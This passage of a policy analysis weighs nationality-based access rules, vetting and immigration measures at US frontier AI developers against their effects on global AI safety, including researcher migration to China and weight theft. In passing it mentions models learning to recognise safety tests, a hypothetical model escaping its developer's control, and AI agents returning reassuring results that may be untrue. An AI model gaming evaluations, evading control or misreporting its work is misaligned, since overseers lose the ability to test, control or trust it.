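Licences don't solve the problem for weapons data, because the policy of denial applies to Chinese nationals whatever the result of their vetting. Khawam and Schnabel's plan would therefore still exclude some people by nationality, but only from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers. This remaining exclusion would mostly affect safety teams.

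#### Help from the government

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June 2026, calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and instructs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Just Security reports that the memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing companies and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help.

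This could ease a conflict with Californian law. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Under the memorandum, agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few defined jobs.

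The right to see a report protects people from mistakes, though. A researcher who loses access on a secret recommendation can't point out that investigators confused her with someone of the same name. Few companies would ignore a warning from an intelligence agency, so its recommendation would in practice decide who gets access. If the agency relied mainly on nationality, the developer would be excluding people by nationality without knowing it. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could reduce this danger by hearing appeals without revealing the evidence to the employee.

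Companies also have to trust the agencies with their personnel records. That may be difficult for Anthropic, which has fought the administration in court and received the June 2026 order days after the memorandum appeared. Foreign employees might be even more reluctant, because the same government decides whether to renew their visas.

#### Faster green cards and citizenship

Congress could shorten the immigration queue for researchers who have passed the most thorough vetting. A green card would end the deemed-export restrictions on a Chinese researcher, and she would no longer count as a foreign person under the arms-export rules. She could then join the weapons-related tests, which no licence could have allowed her to do. Citizenship would also make her eligible for many government jobs, such as testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

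The developer would need to continue vetting researchers after naturalisation, because a new legal status doesn't change where their parents live. Chen already had a green card, and Gong was a citizen. Faster processing would also require new legislation or an exception to the per-country limits on green cards, and other immigrants who had waited for years could fairly object. However, faster processing does give researchers a reason to agree to intrusive checks and to stay in the country afterwards.

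### How accurate the vetting has to be

The invented example also shows what graded vetting would have to achieve to replace a ban. If the developers vetted all 5,000 researchers, seven of whom are spies, with a 2 percent false positive rate, they would wrongly flag about 100 innocent people.

| Measure | Spies stopped | Innocent people excluded | Innocent people per spy stopped | Spies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
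| Ban on the hostile country's 1,000 citizens | 5 | 995 | 200 | 2 |
| Vetting that finds 60 percent of spies | 4.2 | 100 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Vetting that finds 10 percent of spies | 0.7 | 100 | 143 | 6.3 |

Vetting that finds more than about 7 percent of spies excludes fewer innocent people for each spy it stops than the ban does. It would have to find about 71 percent to stop as many spies as the ban. Someone who mainly wants to avoid injustice and keep talent could prefer even mediocre vetting, but fear of a single catastrophic theft could still be a reason to prefer the ban.

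Vetting would wrongly flag people of some nationalities more often than others. If 80 of the 100 people wrongly flagged came from the hostile country, 8 percent of its citizens would lose access, compared with less than 1 percent of everyone else. Vetting would still be a nationality-based measure in effect, and it might still frighten people, but it would displace far fewer of them than a ban.

Nobody appears to have published how often contact reviews at technology companies find spies or wrongly flag innocent people. A developer could measure part of this by giving reviewers real files mixed with invented ones that contain hidden foreign ties, then counting the mistakes. The test would not show how well reviewers detect a trained agent who lies convincingly, so a developer would be unwise to let even a fully vetted citizen copy model weights alone. Requiring a colleague's approval for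 every transfer would protect against a bribed American as well as a coerced foreigner, without excluding anyone.

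## What the movement means for global AI safety

A nationality-based measure can protect one developer's secrets and still make the world less safe. If a rule in San Francisco sends a safety researcher to London and an engineer to Beijing, it changes how carefully companies in all three cities build their models. Some of the main effects improve safety and others reduce it, and each depends on assumptions that reasonable people dispute.

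### Fewer safety researchers where the models are built

A measure weakens safety at the frontier if some safety work needs the newest models and developers can't quickly replace the people who do it. Red-teaming needs those models, but much interpretability research can be done without them. The central estimate is that a general ban on foreign persons using unreleased models would remove about 96 of 800 safety researchers in the United States from their roles.

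Safety researchers who leave are hard to replace quickly, even though MATS, a training programme for safety research, has far more applicants than places. A new fellow doesn't know how the last model's safeguards failed, or which tests the model had learned to recognise. A developer that loses an experienced tester a month before a release has no time to train another.

A better objection is that the same ban displaces about 29 percent of capabilities researchers but only 12 percent of safety researchers. At central values, the country starts with 23 safety researchers for every 100 capabilities researchers, and the ratio rises to 28 per 100 among those still in their roles. If American progress slowed as a result, the remaining safety researchers would have more time to study each model. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could therefore welcome the ban.

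The extra time lasts only while American developers stay ahead, so it will run out if Chinese companies keep their current pace and catch up. The national ratio also counts safety researchers at universities and non-profits, so it could improve even as a developer's own red team shrinks.

### Whether safety knowledge travels with people

The central estimate for either ban is that about four safety researchers would move to China over three years. Chinese developers' safety teams are so small that four experienced researchers would be a noticeable addition if all four joined. Most of the others who leave would go to countries like Britain, which already have many safety researchers.

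Published methods reach China without anyone moving there. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that Chinese scientists tend to cite American research far more than Americans cite Chinese research. A researcher returning to China would mainly add tacit knowledge, such as how to tell whether a model has really improved or has only learned to pass the test.

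Nobody appears to have studied whether a researcher who moves to China changes a developer's practice there. The closest evidence is about institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. A few respected scientists can evidently start a new institution in Beijing, but they were already prominent in China, and the association can't decide when a company releases a model.

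The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted 6,772 AI safety articles with Chinese-affiliated authors between 2019 and 2024, and 11,829 with American-affiliated authors. Annual output rose 365 percent in China and 66 percent in the United States. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* cites Stanford's AI Index as counting 812 papers on responsible AI from China in 2025 and 394 from the United States.

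These counts make a handful of returnees look less important, but they cover much more than research on controlling advanced AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the project defines safety very broadly and that its software sometimes includes the wrong papers. The counts also leave out articles published only in Chinese.

The greatest obstacle is probably the employer, who might move a returning alignment researcher to capabilities work, as project leaders at Chinese companies reportedly prefer. Even some safety methods make models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training on human feedback.

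An outside researcher could look for an effect by comparing Chinese developers that hired safety staff from American companies with those that did not. If the hires mattered, the first group's later models should refuse dangerous requests more often, and those developers should publish safety results more often. There are only about nine large developers, though, so one company's change of strategy could easily hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

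### Capabilities knowledge and a shorter lead

In the central estimates, about 80 capabilities researchers also move to China. Critics of the bans fear that these researchers would help Chinese developers catch up, and that American companies would then cut their testing. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months testing a model and still release it first, but a developer with a one-month lead can't.

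By one measure, the United States has only a small lead over China left to lose. CIW reports that in March 2026 China's best model trailed the best American one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. However, a gap in votes can't be converted into a lead in months, and the ranking doesn't cover unreleased models.

Many people think a shortage of computing power limits Chinese developers more than a shortage of talent does. According to CIW, private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, though Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. China also already has many researchers. The 80 newcomers would equal less than 1 percent of the roughly 10,400 China-based authors at a leading 2025 conference. Fortune (2026) notes that more AI researchers still enter the United States than leave it.

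The shortage of chips makes an average extra engineer less useful in Beijing, because she has to wait for computing time, but it makes the few who know how to train models with less computing power more useful. Training the same model with 20 percent less computing power helps a company as much as having 25 percent more chips. The effect on the lead therefore depends less on whether 80 or 40 people move than on whether a few of them know methods that Chinese companies haven't already found.

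### Fewer stolen models

Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and pass copies to others. A security measure that prevents a theft keeps a dangerous model in fewer hands. The benefit is large only if the likely thief is an insider whom the measure covers and the model's abilities would not soon spread anyway.

Thieves don't always need an insider. Metz and Tan describe a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology. They also report that analysts like Matt Sheehan think the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage. That may be true for American research as a whole, but it doesn't follow that it's true for the few people who can copy the weights of a frontier model.

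If preventing a theft delays the spread of an ability by only a few months, the value of the delay depends on the kind of danger the ability poses. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, defenders can use those months to repair them, so the model does less harm when others get it. Defenders have no comparable repair against a model that can explain how to make a pathogen. The delay still gives governments time to stock vaccines and screen DNA orders, but much of the danger remains when the delay ends.

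### Working ties and the boycott after the First World War

Nationality-based security measures reduce the number of researchers from different countries who have worked together, and who may be able to help their governments in a crisis. If the Chinese government warned American officials that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, the officials would have to decide quickly whether to believe it. They might ask a scientist who had once worked with the person sending the warning.

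The best evidence of what happens when rival countries' scientists lose contact comes from the First World War and its aftermath. The war stopped most exchange between the Allies and the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists then excluded their opponents from most international associations and conferences as punishment for supporting the war, and officially ended this boycott only in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses library stamps at Harvard to track how long journals took to arrive. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Germany sent 70 mathematicians to the international mathematics congress in 1912 and none to those of 1920 and 1924.

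The economists examined papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home. Citations to the other camp's prewar work did not fall disproportionately. This suggests that the drop happened because scientists did not know about the new research, rather than because they refused to cite an enemy.

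Iaria and his co-authors measured the effect on output by comparing university scientists, 8,734 in all, in fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp with those in fields that had relied on the best research from home. For example, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to frontier research had been to work from the Central Powers, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Output fell most among the most productive scientists. The estimates account for the general disruption of the war, and they hold up when chemists, who did the most weapons research, are excluded.

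A nationality-based measure would not stop anyone from downloading a paper, so it should do far less damage outside frontier developers' secret work. The study also measured scientific output, not trust. Its most relevant result for a future crisis may be that contact recovered slowly. The two camps' paper titles had become less alike during the war and did not return to their earlier similarity until 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

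#### What co-authorship shows now

American and Chinese scientists are far from ending their collaboration on AI. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that they wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 a year earlier. Their share of all papers fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

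*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a decline in the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between American and Chinese researchers, which it attributes to political tension. It cites an earlier AI Index, which found that joint US-China AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew only 2.1 percent in the final year.

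*The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The drop was 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Security rules should affect engineering far more than psychology, so politics may not be the main cause. The growth of research within China probably explains much of the decline. As China gains capable researchers, its scientists can write more papers with each other, which lowers the international share even if they work with as many foreigners as before.

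Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Their comparison leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it is of little use for judging recent measures. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Whether China ranks above Britain also depends on what counts as safety research. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which covers research on bias in AI, found 29 joint papers between the United States and Britain and 13 between the United States and China.

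Researchers in other countries can also link American and Chinese research. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that between 2000 and 2021 Canada, Japan, France and several others became more closely connected to both. A Chinese researcher who leaves California for Montreal may therefore stay in touch with colleagues in the United States and China, perhaps more easily than if she had stayed and feared an investigation.

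#### Whether governments need these ties

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, on the risks and benefits of AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

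At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. The channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Researchers who know their counterparts personally could help keep such contacts going. In March 2026, for example, members of the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

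Sceptics can reply that rivals cooperate when it suits them, whether or not their scientists are friends. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a guest, Edelman, describes a long-running dialogue on AI and national security as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The Cold War supports his view, since the two superpowers cooperated even though very few Soviet physicists had ever worked in American laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues recall that American and Soviet teams worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, and that the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations.

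So countries can reach an agreement without a shared past, but they probably need to do technical work together. For a limit on large training runs, for instance, they would need a way to check a data centre without revealing the model weights inside it, and both would have to believe that the method worked. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on such verification well suited to cooperation between rivals. Barring some foreigners from company models need not prevent this cooperation, but a campaign of investigations might, because the American researchers best able to work with Chinese colleagues would have the most reason to avoid doing so.

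### Three judgements that decide the balance

Whether a general ban helps or harms global safety depends largely on how much safety work matters at the frontier, how well safety knowledge transfers and how dangerous a narrow lead is. An invented scale can illustrate this, with one unit equal to a year's work by a safety researcher who has access to the newest models. The count covers the first year after the 96 safety researchers have lost their roles and the four safety and 80 capabilities researchers have reached China.

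An optimist thinks that losing access makes a safety researcher a fifth less useful, that each one who moves to China is worth five units there because the field there is so small, and that the lead over China doesn't matter. A pessimist thinks that losing access makes a safety researcher four-fifths less useful, that each one who moves to China is worth half a unit, and that each capabilities researcher who moves there does half a unit of harm.

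| Effect, in units | Optimist | Pessimist | Optimist who worries about the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work lost at the frontier | −19 | −77 | −19 |
| Safety knowledge gained in China | +20 | +2 | +20 |
| Harm from a shorter lead | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Total | +1 | −115 | −39 |
| Total if the ban also prevents thefts worth 100 units | +101 | −15 | +61 |

The last row assumes the ban has a 10 percent chance of preventing a theft that would do 1,000 units of harm. In that case, the optimist who worries about the lead should support the ban, but the pessimist should still oppose it. If the chance were 1 percent, it would add only 10 units to the ban's value, and neither would support it. The table leaves out the slower pace of American research and the loss of working ties because nobody has a reasonable way to quantify them.

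### One rule that helps and one that harms

Suppose an American developer has a model that can break into the computers of banks and power companies, and no competitor will match it for six months. The developer has strong defences against hackers, so the easiest way to steal the weights is through an employee. The government bars citizens of one hostile state from handling raw weights, but lets them keep using the model.

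Fifteen of the company's 1,000 researchers lose that access. They move to similar work in the same building, and perhaps one or two leave the country. If five in every 1,000 such citizens are spies, as in the earlier invented example, there is about a 7 percent chance that at least one of the 15 is. Safety testing continues as before, and banks are more likely to repair their software before anyone else gets the model. This rule probably makes the world safer, although it is unfair to the innocent people it moves. It would add little protection if the company already required a colleague's approval for every transfer of weights.

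Suppose the government bars every foreign person from every unreleased model, with a day's notice. A developer has planned six weeks of testing for its next model by a red team of 20, or 120 person-weeks. Eight of the testers are foreign and lose access. The other 12 can do 72 person-weeks of work in six weeks, so they would need ten weeks to finish the plan. A Chinese competitor is about to release a similar model, so the company keeps to its six-week schedule and leaves 48 person-weeks of testing undone.

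Two of the eight move to London, where the AI Security Institute can't lawfully test the model either. Over the next two years, six engineers join a company in Beijing and show it how to train models more cheaply. Meanwhile, a foreign government copies some of the model's abilities through ordinary customer accounts, which the ban doesn't affect. The ban has left the model less tested and the lead smaller.

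### When AI systems do much of the research

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of their research. This could make an individual researcher matter less or more. Suppose a team has ten people, each directing AI agents that do the work of nine more people, so the team produces as much as 100 people. If one person leaves and her colleagues can take over her agents, the team loses only her own work, or 1 percent of its output. If her colleagues already supervise as many agents as they can, the team loses 10 percent.

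When a researcher leaves, colleagues can most easily take over work whose results a program can score, such as using AI agents to make training code run faster. Automation should therefore make many capabilities engineers less important, and it makes computing power even more valuable compared with people. An engineer who moves to Beijing leaves her agents and chips behind, and Chinese companies' own agents may soon be able to find the methods she remembers.

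It is harder to rely on AI agents to choose which safety problem to study or to judge whether an agent's reassuring result is true. The agents may also be the systems whose safety is in question, so a developer has good reason to keep experienced people in charge of them. Losing one of the few people who make these judgments well could matter more than losing several safety researchers would have in 2023.

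Automation also makes it more harmful to safety research to ban foreign researchers from using unreleased models. Safety researchers used to mainly test these models, but now they also use them as tools for other work. If 80 percent of foreign safety researchers needed them, rather than the 40 percent in the central estimate, the number who lost their roles would double to about 192. Many could use public models instead, and the effect on their work would depend on how far those models lag behind the developers' unreleased ones.

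Supporters of strict security can draw the opposite conclusion from the same change. Someone who steals the weights of a model that does research also gains research capacity without needing any researchers to immigrate. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so the theft would be worth much more to a state with large data centres than to a small criminal group.
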